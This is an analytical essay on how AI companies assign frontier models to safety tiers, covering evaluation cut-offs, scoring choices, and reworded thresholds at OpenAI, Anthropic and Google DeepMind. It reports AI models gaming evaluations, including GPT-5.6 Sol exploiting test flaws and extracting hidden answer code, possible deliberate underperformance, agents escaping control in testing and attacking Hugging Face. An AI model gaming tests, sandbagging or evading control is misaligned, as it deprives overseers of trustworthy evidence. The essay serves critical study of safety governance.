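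The omission is less clearly a broken promise than the complaint suggests. Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to assign tiers to each new model, but according to the passage that introduces the tiers, OpenAI estimates risks with them "where appropriate and practicable". The passage also calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Such qualifications let a developer that classifies its own models publish no tier at all, rather than a high or low one.

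California sued OpenAI two months later. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, published by the California Attorney General's Office on November 15, 2026, accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

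No court has yet tested these allegations, and a breach of safety policy would not by itself show that OpenAI had put a model in the wrong tier. But the suit could produce internal records of what employees believed about a model when the company rated it, evidence that the debate over AI tiers has lacked. The California Attorney General's Office complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

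## How the choice of evidence decides the level

Companies write thresholds in words, such as "meaningful assistance" to a novice, and no test directly measures whether a model meets them. A company therefore chooses a task to represent the ability, runs the model on it, scores the results, compares the score with a cut-off and judges what the comparison means. Each step involves choices, so two honest teams could test the same model against the same threshold and assign different levels.

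### From a phrase to a score

OpenAI documents these steps most fully for biological weapons. Its High threshold covers a model that gives "novices", people with basic relevant training, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI hypothesises that a novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge gained through practice, so it tests models on troubleshooting laboratory procedures. If novices mostly fail for some other reason, such as a lack of materials, these tests measure the wrong thing, however carefully OpenAI scores them.

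OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the cut-offs for four such tests and the results for Astra, the company's most capable model at the time.

| Test | Source of the cut-off | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published procedures, 108 questions | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
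| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | The experts' most common answer to each question | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished procedures, 156 questions | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Some of the cut-offs are based on little evidence, though they look precise. The 80th percentile of 12 people depends on the scores of one or two of them. OpenAI set the cut-offs for some newer tests of Critical ability in biology after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that choosing the cut-offs was difficult.

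On the tacit knowledge test, the scoring rule determines whether Astra's score is above the cut-off. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions about biology, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, which is below the cut-off, and refused 16. Counting the refusals as correct raises the total to 54, which is above it. SecureBio, an outside tester, leaves refusals out of its own scores. That method would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86 percent, which is also above the cut-off. OpenAI uses the rule that yields the highest score, which is the cautious choice for a test of dangerous ability.

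Astra exceeded the cut-offs on three of the four tests once OpenAI adjusted for refusals. Two of those three tests may have become too easy to distinguish between models, and OpenAI is considering retiring them. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution. This fits its Preparedness Framework, which calls such cut-offs "indicative thresholds". OpenAI sets them in advance, and exceeding them is a sign that a model *may* have reached a level. Its Safety Advisory Group then makes an overall judgement, and can first ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory trials.

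### Counting attempts and cheating

Suppose a model solves 12 percent of tasks in one attempt, and the cut-off is 20 percent. Testers then allow five attempts at each task and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent and the tasks are equally hard, the chance that all five fail is 0.88 to the fifth power, or about 53 percent. The model therefore solves about 47 percent of the tasks and passes. Two attempts would also be enough, since they give about 23 percent.

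Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts help less. A model that always solves the same 12 percent of tasks and never solves the others will still score 12 percent after five attempts. The 47 percent is the most that five independent attempts could yield.

The right number of attempts to give a model in a test depends on the danger being tested. A hacker can usually see whether an attack worked and try again, while someone growing a virus may lose weeks with each failure. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests count attempts in different ways. In the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, OpenAI explained that it scored single attempts on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, because consistency affects an attacker's costs and repeated attempts may alert defenders. On ExploitBench, which covers flaws in a browser component, it combined a model's achievements across five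 attempts. Both choices are defensible, but a company that chose its method after seeing the scores could also choose which level the model was assigned.

Cheating creates a similar problem. METR (2026), which independently tests AI models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited flaws in the tests, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

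| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged the model to be below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable, although a judgement based partly on the trend could miss a model that departs from it.

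The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposed in May 2026 that OpenAI replace the Critical threshold with a number. The company would halt when a model's METR time horizon passed two months (roughly 330 hours of full-time work), as evaluated by an independent body. The essay is right to criticize the existing threshold, because OpenAI has no operational definition of a "generational" improvement in its models. But GPT-5.6 Sol would have been either 3 percent or more than 80 percent of the way to two months, depending on how METR counted cheating, so a numerical threshold also needs a scoring rule.

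### Astra's score on real research bugs

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, which it rated Critical in cybersecurity, did not reach High in AI self-improvement. High in that category means that a model is comparable to a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher.

OpenAI explicitly compared only one result with a cut-off, Astra's score on a debugging test. The test uses 41 real bugs that arose in OpenAI's research experiments and took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. Astra scored 78.05 percent, which OpenAI described as "below our indicative threshold for High capability".

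OpenAI did not state that threshold in the text of the card, although it stated the cut-offs for biology. The text of the GPT-5.6 card, which introduced the test, gives no figure either, nor does the Preparedness Framework, which predates the test. In the framework, OpenAI promises to publish its evaluations and reasoning but does not mention publishing cut-offs. OpenAI may well have set the threshold before it tested Astra, as its policy requires, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

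The missing threshold matters because the test is small. Astra solved 32 of 41 bugs, or 78.05 percent. One more would have raised its score to 80.5 percent, enough to pass a threshold of 80 percent. If we treat the bugs as a random sample of those that OpenAI's researchers meet, the 95 percent interval for Astra's true success rate runs from roughly 63 to 88 percent, clearly below a threshold of 95 percent. The interval leaves out the uncertainty that comes from OpenAI choosing which bugs to include.

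OpenAI had replaced its main self-improvement tests only one model earlier, with the launch of GPT-5.6. It dropped Monorepo-Bench, in which models make requested changes to code, because scores were nearing the maximum. It dropped another test, OPQA, because some of its problems were impossible to solve under test conditions. The new set has five tests:

- debugging research experiments
- writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware
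- speeding up the training of a small language model
- improving an existing model within five hours on one processor
- solving 72 problems in the style of machine learning competitions

These were good reasons to change the tests, since failing an impossible problem does not show that a model is weak. But the change meant that new results could not be compared with those of earlier models. Without the old and new cut-offs, outsiders cannot tell whether High became easier or harder to reach.

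Debugging is also only part of what a research engineer does. OpenAI chose it because bugs waste computing power and researchers' time, and it expects debugging to be an early sign of broader research ability. But the share of bugs a model fixes doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. Researchers might still have to wait for computing power after a model fixes every bug, or might save several days a week with a model that fixes only half.

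Astra looks weaker on a different set of tasks. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 research tasks from about 60 AI researchers. Yi and Gosai score a model by the share of the gap it closes between a working baseline and the best possible score. If the baseline solves 11 percent of problems and the model solves 74 percent, the model has closed 63 of the remaining 89 points, or 71 percent of the gap. Astra closed 25 to 26 percent of the gap on average, and no model they tested averaged more than 6.2 percent on tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model.

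The best possible score may be perfect accuracy, which no person could reach, so this result does not mean that Astra can do a quarter of a researcher's job. It also does not contradict the 78 percent on debugging, but a company would get a very different impression of how close Astra was to High depending on which of the two tests it relied on.

### The "automated research intern"

Three days after the Astra card, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September, meaning a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This seems hard to reconcile with a finding that Astra was below High.

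The two statements do not strictly conflict, because the intern goal concerns what a system can do, while High concerns how much a model helps every researcher. An intern is also junior to a mid-career engineer, although a task that takes a skilled researcher several days is demanding for an intern. Human help was also still important, as people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months.

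In the announcement, OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure measures how long the agents ran, and an agent can run for eight hours without producing anything useful. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless described it as more than three days of research output. Use was also uneven. The median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day, while those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The average across the organisation could therefore be high even if some researchers did not yet have the equivalent of an assistant.

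Even so, the announcement contains evidence that should have been used in the classification. The High threshold is about the model's effect on OpenAI's own researchers, and records of their work are more direct evidence of that effect than a set of 41 bugs. OpenAI reported only the five tests in the self-improvement section of the Astra card. That section should also have discussed an earlier episode, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, in which GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a loosely specified prompt. An OpenAI researcher said a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

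OpenAI stated no numerical pass mark for the intern goal either. Within one week, it declared this prestigious goal met and a safety threshold not met, and outsiders had no published number to check either decision against.

Some evidence counts against the suspicion that OpenAI was avoiding the higher rating. A High rating for self-improvement requires only security controls, which Astra already needed because of its other ratings, so OpenAI had little to gain by withholding it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, gave that rating to Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model the company had released at that level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised OpenAI for "admitting this rather than dodging". On Yi and Gosai's tasks, the successor closed 29.7 percent of the gap, only about four points more than Astra. This suggests that Astra may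 have been close to the threshold in September, though OpenAI used different tasks.

### Anthropic's judgement on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its entry-level researcher threshold, then called AI R&D-4. This finding also depended on judgement, and Anthropic admitted that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It had noticed the problem with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, so when it launched that model, it promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. This made the classification matter less, which is sensible when tests can no longer settle it. But outsiders mostly have to take an expert's impression on trust, whereas they can dispute a cut-off if they know what it is.

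Objective tests can mislead too. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reported that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. These were best-of-N, in which testers keep the best of several answers, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Leaving out best-of-N could change a model's level, because it can have the same effect as the extra attempts that raised a score from 12 to 47 percent.

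Anthropic believed that the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low, and it had already disclosed the gaps in its internal report. The review also found that tests in one area had not been designed to establish the policy's safety margin, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It had also finished its latest evaluations three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation, and it then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may produce better tests, but it also increases the time in which a model could cross a threshold unnoticed.

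Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, which pushes its classification towards the lower level. Models may also underperform in tests of their own accord, and developers cannot always detect this.

### Ruling in and ruling out

For some thresholds, one success is nearly enough to show that a model has the ability. Failures are much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the model might have succeeded with better tools, more time or another prompt. Even a model with a 35 percent chance of solving each of seven tasks will fail all seven about 5 percent of the time.

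Two tests of Astra's hacking ability show the difference. Irregular, a security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to attack a widely used browser. It took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, so the experts would have found no working attack if they had stopped after a day. Twelve hours later, Astra had adapted the attack to the official release.

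OpenAI ruled out the Critical level for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model produced no working exploit of critical severity against the software projects in the test. OpenAI then applied the same conclusion to two smaller models because they scored lower on other tests. The conclusion that the models lacked the ability altogether went further than the evidence, which covered only those projects and that amount of effort.

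Thresholds that describe an overall effect are hard to prove in either direction. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in its work on Luna, but one success cannot show that a model helps every researcher as much as an engineer would. When the evidence is inconclusive, the level depends on whether someone has to prove that the model reaches the threshold or that it does not. In August, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, and it added security restrictions before it had a final answer. For self-improvement, it announced that Astra did not reach High. The debugging test would have needed a cut-off above roughly 88 percent to support that conclusion at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With a lower cut-off, the score could show only that Astra had not been proved to be High.

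## When a threshold is reworded

A company can also keep the name of a level or threshold but change the condition for reaching it, which is called definition drift. A model close to the old threshold may then be well below the new one, or above it, even though nobody has changed or retested the model.

Anthropic published five wordings of its threshold for automated AI research between October 2024 and July 2026, and in November 2026 it declared the threshold met.

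### Five wordings in 21 months

A model could meet the October 2024 policy's threshold in either of two ways. It could do all the work of a junior researcher, or it could greatly speed up the growth of effective compute, a measure that combines training computation with improvements in methods. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, multiplying 4.2-fold growth in computation by a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and an informally estimated 3-fold gain from enhancements after training. Two years at that rate would give 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold growth, which the company rounded to about 1,000.

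| In force from | Condition | What the speed is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Either automating the work of "an entry-level remote-only Researcher", or a year of growth "equivalent to two years of the average rate of progress" | The average for 2018 to 2024 |
| March 2025 | The same two conditions as separate thresholds, AI R&D-4 (the junior researcher) and AI R&D-5 (the speed) | The same average |
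| February 2026 | A model able to "compress two years" of "AI progress", at the earlier pace, into one | 2018 to 2024 |
| April 2026 | Either replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or "double the rate of progress", observed or expected | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
| July 2026 | The same two conditions | That rate and also "the fastest rate of extended progress" Anthropic has seen without such help |

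The merger of February 2026 removed the test of whether a model could replace a junior researcher. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the threshold concerns AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of "large, top-tier teams", and the only working test is speed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) restored a test of automation but made it much harder, since models now had to be able to replace the whole research staff instead of one junior researcher.

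### A case that the wordings decide differently

Suppose that good ideas become scarce and, without AI tools, progress would slow to half its former rate. AI tools make up the difference, so progress continues at its former rate. Someone who tracked only the abilities of new models would not notice that half of this progress depended on AI.

Under the October 2024 and March 2025 wordings, this does not meet the speed condition. Both compare progress with a historical average, and if that average is the former rate, each year brings one year's worth of progress instead of the required two. Whether it meets the other condition is less clear. AI that contributes this much might also be able to do everything a junior researcher does, which would put it over the October 2024 threshold and AI R&D-4, but not AI R&D-5.

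The February 2026 wording gives the same answer on speed if "AI progress" means the progress of the whole field. But readers pointed out that the phrase could also mean "doubling the productivity of researchers", which Anthropic acknowledged in April. On that reading the answer is yes, because researchers in this case achieve at least twice as much with AI as they would without it.

The April 2026 wording compares actual progress with the rate expected without AI. In this case, actual progress is double that rate, which meets the speed condition. Automation must also be a plausible cause, and the trend must be one that "could lead to even greater acceleration", which is easy to satisfy. A literal reader would conclude that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, the opposite of the answer under the earlier wording. Anthropic described the April edits as minor on its page of policy updates and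 wrote that they did not significantly change the substance. It was more candid in the policy's changelog, which mentions "some substantive changes".

The July wording reverses it again. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic addresses almost the same question and says it "would not" consider the threshold crossed if progress were constant or slowing, but dramatically faster than it would be without AI. It reasons that if other factors keep offsetting AI's contribution, progress may well continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. The new text also requires that even greater acceleration "seems likely", while the April text required only that it could happen.

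The reasoning suits the threshold's purpose, which Anthropic describes as capturing the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, where AI makes AI better at an increasing pace. AI that only compensates for a slowdown has not started such a process. But if a chip shortage caused the slowdown and then cleared, the same AI tools could suddenly double the former rate of progress, and Anthropic would cross the threshold without any change in its models. The April wording would have given warning of this. Because the July wording also covers progress that Anthropic expects, it can still give warning, but only if someone at the company foresees the end of the shortage.

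### What doubled progress means

In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Gains multiply from year to year, so doubled progress, or two normal years' progress in one, means an 81-fold gain. An 18-fold gain, twice the normal year's, takes only about 1.3 years at the normal pace, so a company that achieved it in one year would have sped up by about a third.

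The 2024 policy put two years of progress at about 1,000-fold, far above the 81-fold in the 2026 example. This doesn't show that Anthropic lowered the threshold, because the example's ninefold year is only an illustration and leaves out enhancements after training. Without those enhancements, the 2024 estimate of annual growth falls from 35-fold to about 12-fold, or about 140-fold over two years. The choice of baseline still matters a lot, since a year of 100-fold growth would exceed the threshold in the 2026 example but reach only a tenth of the 2024 figure.

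Doubling researchers' productivity would have a much smaller effect than doubling progress. In the simple model that Cotra sets out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), computing power and algorithms each normally improve 3-fold a year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling progress means fitting two years' gains, or 81-fold, into one year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three times their usual pace because 27 is 3 × 3 × 3. (Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times.) Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so tripling the pace through extra labour alone takes more than triple the labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, it takes nine times as much.

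Doubling the labour would raise the pace of algorithmic improvement by a factor of only about 1.4. In Anthropic's example, the yearly gain would rise from 9-fold to about 14-fold, an acceleration of roughly 20 percent. The April clarification therefore ruled out a reading under which the company would have crossed the threshold much earlier. Anthropic's claim that it had always meant total progress is credible, because its 2024 and 2025 policies both measured effective compute.

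### Just below two

The July wording took effect on July 8, and a close case arose almost at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of July 15. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was an acceleration by a factor just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall figure might plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

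Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR also examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), abilities were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Outsiders cannot check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)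 reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

On November 10, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its share-offering prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, the company had stated in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

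Zinner points out that both statements can be true, and the April rewording helps explain how. The February threshold covered what "a model" could do. Since April, it has also covered a pace of progress that Anthropic merely expects. Under the February wording, the company could perhaps have kept saying the threshold was unmet as long as each new model fell short, so in this respect the threshold is easier to trigger in the later texts.

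### Other terms that changed their meaning

In Anthropic's first policy, "ASL" described both models and safeguards, so people could speak of an ASL-2 model. Since October 2024, the term has described only safeguards. Anthropic said this let it match protections to particular abilities instead of broad classes of model. For example, a model might need better protection against theft without needing stricter limits on what users can ask.

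Because of this change, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, the label described the model's protections and left open what the model could do. In the 2023 sense, calling it an ASL-3 model would have described its abilities. Version 3.0 narrowed the term further, to safeguards that the company already maintains, because Anthropic found it "overly rigid" to list specific controls for future abilities.

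Anthropic had earlier committed to define the evaluations for the next ASL by the time it developed models at the current one, which depended on the original meaning of ASL. It dropped this commitment in March 2025, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The explanation fits the 2024 change, because under a policy that no longer sorts models into ASLs, there is no "ASL-3 model" whose development could mark the deadline. But the commitment had also required Anthropic to decide what would count as too dangerous before it had a model that might qualify. Anthropic now promises instead to reconsider all thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards, so it can postpone that decision until the upgrade.

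Anthropic made this change less than two months before it launched Opus 4. The policy's changelog lists both the dropped commitment and the new one, but the entry on the company's updates page mentions only the new one.

### Categories that companies removed or narrowed

A company can also stop tracking a type of risk altogether. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded models on persuasion and would have blocked the release of a model rated High. OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium, one step below, and no model had reached High when the April 2025 version removed the category. After that, a persuasion rating could no longer block a release. OpenAI said it would deal with the risk through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and through investigations of misuse.

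Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a CCL for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's separate framework for legal compliance now lists harmful manipulation too, though still without tiers. These additions are some evidence that developers don't consider the risk too small to track. They don't contradict OpenAI's earlier argument, which was only that other measures suited the risk better.

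Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its weapons thresholds, which now cover only chemical and biological weapons. The new table leaves out cyber operations, which the 2024 and 2025 policies had listed as an ability that needed investigation, without setting a threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds this omission odd, although he understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own.

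A later change to the threshold for novel weapons is harder to classify as stricter or looser, because it lowered the required damage but narrowed the kind of help that counts. In February 2026, the threshold covered models that significantly help groups such as expert-backed teams to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May, a model must be able to substitute for scarce specialists, but the weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19. A model that made existing specialists much faster without replacing any of them might have met the old condition and would probably miss the new one. Mowshowitz considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

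### Google DeepMind's number

Google DeepMind has twice reworded its critical capability level (CCL) for AI that speeds up AI research. The first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, gave the example of tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. The February 2025 version changed this to doubling the overall pace of AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024. The September 2025 version has no number and refers only to progress that accelerates substantially from historical rates.

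Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress and doubling the pace of overall progress may describe the same year, even though going from three to two looks like lowering the bar. If computing power and algorithms each normally triple in a year, overall progress is normally ninefold, and doubling its pace gives an 81-fold gain. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress gives a 27-fold gain, which the normal growth in computing power also raises to 81-fold.

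Dropping the number matters more, because with a range as wide as the one METR reported for Anthropic, a company could defend either answer on whether progress had accelerated "substantially". The condition also changed from what a model could do to what someone has used it to do. A developer that has a model with the required capability but has not yet used it for research would have reached the 2024 threshold but not the current one.

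### AGI in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft

Definitions can also have direct financial consequences. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology originally excluded AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies instead tied AGI to systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits.

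The profit test is easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it measures commercial success. A system that outperformed every human expert while losing money would not count, and a very profitable advertising tool might.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI. A further amendment in April 2026 extended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft until 2030, regardless of technical progress. AGI now seems to have little effect on payments between the two companies.

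OpenAI could not redefine AGI alone, because Microsoft stood to lose a great deal from an early declaration. A company that rewords its own safety threshold, however, does not need the agreement of the people the threshold protects.

### Learning or convenience

Companies may reword thresholds because they have learned something. Anthropic wrote its first research threshold before any of its models came close to reaching it, and the company has since found the start of recursive self-improvement "difficult to operationalize". A company that kept a faulty wording could have to apply expensive safeguards to a harmless model, or could miss a dangerous one. Karnofsky notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy always allowed revision, although it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself.

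The less charitable explanation is that a company finds faults in a threshold when the threshold is about to constrain it. Mowshowitz expects that if a leading developer's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically has not. He would still like them to honour thresholds they now think are mistaken, because people under pressure to release a model will find reasons why a threshold should not count. He accepts that some loosening must be possible, since otherwise nobody would write strict rules.

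Both explanations predict that rewording will cluster around models near the line. That is when the cost becomes real, and also when staff first have to apply the definition to a difficult case. Timing alone is therefore weak evidence, and it helps to look at several signs:

- Direction. A company that is learning should sometimes find that a threshold was too lax. If every change makes the threshold harder to reach, convenience becomes more likely.
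- Timing. A change is most suspicious when the company already has a model's test results and has not yet announced its level.
- Published reasons. A good reason identifies a case that the old wording gets wrong, so that outsiders can test the claim. "More flexible" could justify almost anything.
- Past models. A company can show the effect of a change by classifying its earlier models under both wordings.

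The July 2026 revision made the threshold harder to reach than it was in April, one week before Anthropic was to assess models that it placed just below it. But Anthropic explained the change with a specific case, and it declared the threshold met four months later. If the company wanted to avoid that declaration, the revision gained it little time.

The February 2026 change also made the threshold harder to reach. A model had only needed to be able to replace one junior researcher to reach AI R&D-4, but the merged threshold required a doubling of progress. Anthropic acknowledged the gap this left, writing that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds. The new threshold in principle also covered fields such as energy and robotics, but the company planned to test only AI research for the time being.

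The timing also looks bad, because the new policy took effect two weeks after Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4 while admitting that it was hard to rule out that the model had reached that threshold. A complete rewrite almost certainly takes longer than two weeks, so that determination probably did not prompt it. However, Anthropic had already faced the same difficulty with Opus 4.5 and could expect it to grow with the next model.

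The change is less well explained than the July revision. The changelog calls it a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to an announcement. The policy's introduction argues that one company's pause could leave the world less safe if its competitors carried on. That argument supports changing what a company must do at a threshold, but it doesn't explain why the ability to replace a junior researcher should no longer be a threshold.

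No model had exceeded AI R&D-4, so there was nothing to reclassify. Anthropic reassessed Opus 4.6 in its February Risk Report and concluded that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that the argument ignored the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, a stage that an earlier threshold could have marked.

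Mowshowitz reports that two later models, Mythos Preview and an unreleased successor, scored 54.8 percent and 62.8 percent on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic could show what the merger changed by stating whether it would have placed either model above AI R&D-4.

Three of the signs suggest the rewording was for convenience or are inconclusive, but dropping AI R&D-4 spared Anthropic little work. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required two things at that threshold: ASL-3 security, which the company had already introduced with Opus 4, and a written case about misalignment, which its sabotage reports already came close to providing. The expensive requirement, security against state-backed attackers, belonged to AI R&D-5, and Anthropic kept the condition for AI R&D-5 almost unchanged when it merged the thresholds. It avoided that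 expense by changing what the threshold required, which it could have done without rewording the threshold.

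## When the same level comes to require something else

A level can keep its name while the duties attached to it change. This consequence drift can help a developer more than rewording the threshold would, because the developer has less reason to dispute its model's level once the duties are lighter.

In September 2026, OpenAI released a model rated Critical, which the company's first safety framework seemed to prohibit. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped what many people understood as a promise to pause.

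### What Critical meant in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels of risk, from Low to Critical, and gave each model two scores in each category. Testers first measured the risk without safeguards, using versions of the model tuned for the misuse in question, then added the safeguards and repeated the tests. OpenAI could release the model only if its score with safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was High or lower. OpenAI (2025) restated both rules in February 2025, two months before replacing them.

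Suppose a model could attack well-protected software on its own and scored High before safeguards. If training it to refuse requests for such attacks lowered its score to Medium, OpenAI could release it. If its score after safeguards stayed at High, OpenAI could keep developing the model but not release it. If that score were Critical, OpenAI would have to stop all development except work to make the model safer.

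Since April 2025, OpenAI's labels have described only what a model can do, so safeguards no longer lower them. The company decides separately whether the safeguards are good enough.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the label grades | Risk, before and after safeguards | Capability |
| Condition for release | Risk of Medium or lower after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
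| Condition for further development | Risk of High or lower after safeguards | For a Critical model, the same test of safeguards, with a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| How OpenAI checks safeguards | Repeats the capability tests | Assesses each safeguard |

A Critical rating today therefore corresponds to the first of the two 2023 scores, and releasing a Critical model does not by itself break the old rule.

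OpenAI fairly called the old practice of retesting the model "flawed", because a model may refuse every request in a test and still comply once someone finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around its refusals. But the new method ends in a judgement about what is sufficient instead of a defined level. OpenAI also removed the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no operational part in its work. That description doesn't fit Medium well, since it had been the highest level at which OpenAI could release a model.

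*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch site, called the new version "clearly better" in structure but "totally inadequate", especially on misalignment. It objected that the safeguards sections generally did not state how much assurance OpenAI needed, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It also pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical models. OpenAI had acknowledged some of this in the framework, saying it expected to update the document again before any model reached the Critical level.

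### Astra's rating and release

OpenAI started pausing work before it suspected that Astra was Critical. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, of the latest models it intended to release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

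On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

The pause was partial. OpenAI said that by August 18 some Astra training and testing met the new requirements, but a significant number of other workloads and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained paused. OpenAI restarted a large run on August 28, confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released Astra on September 3.

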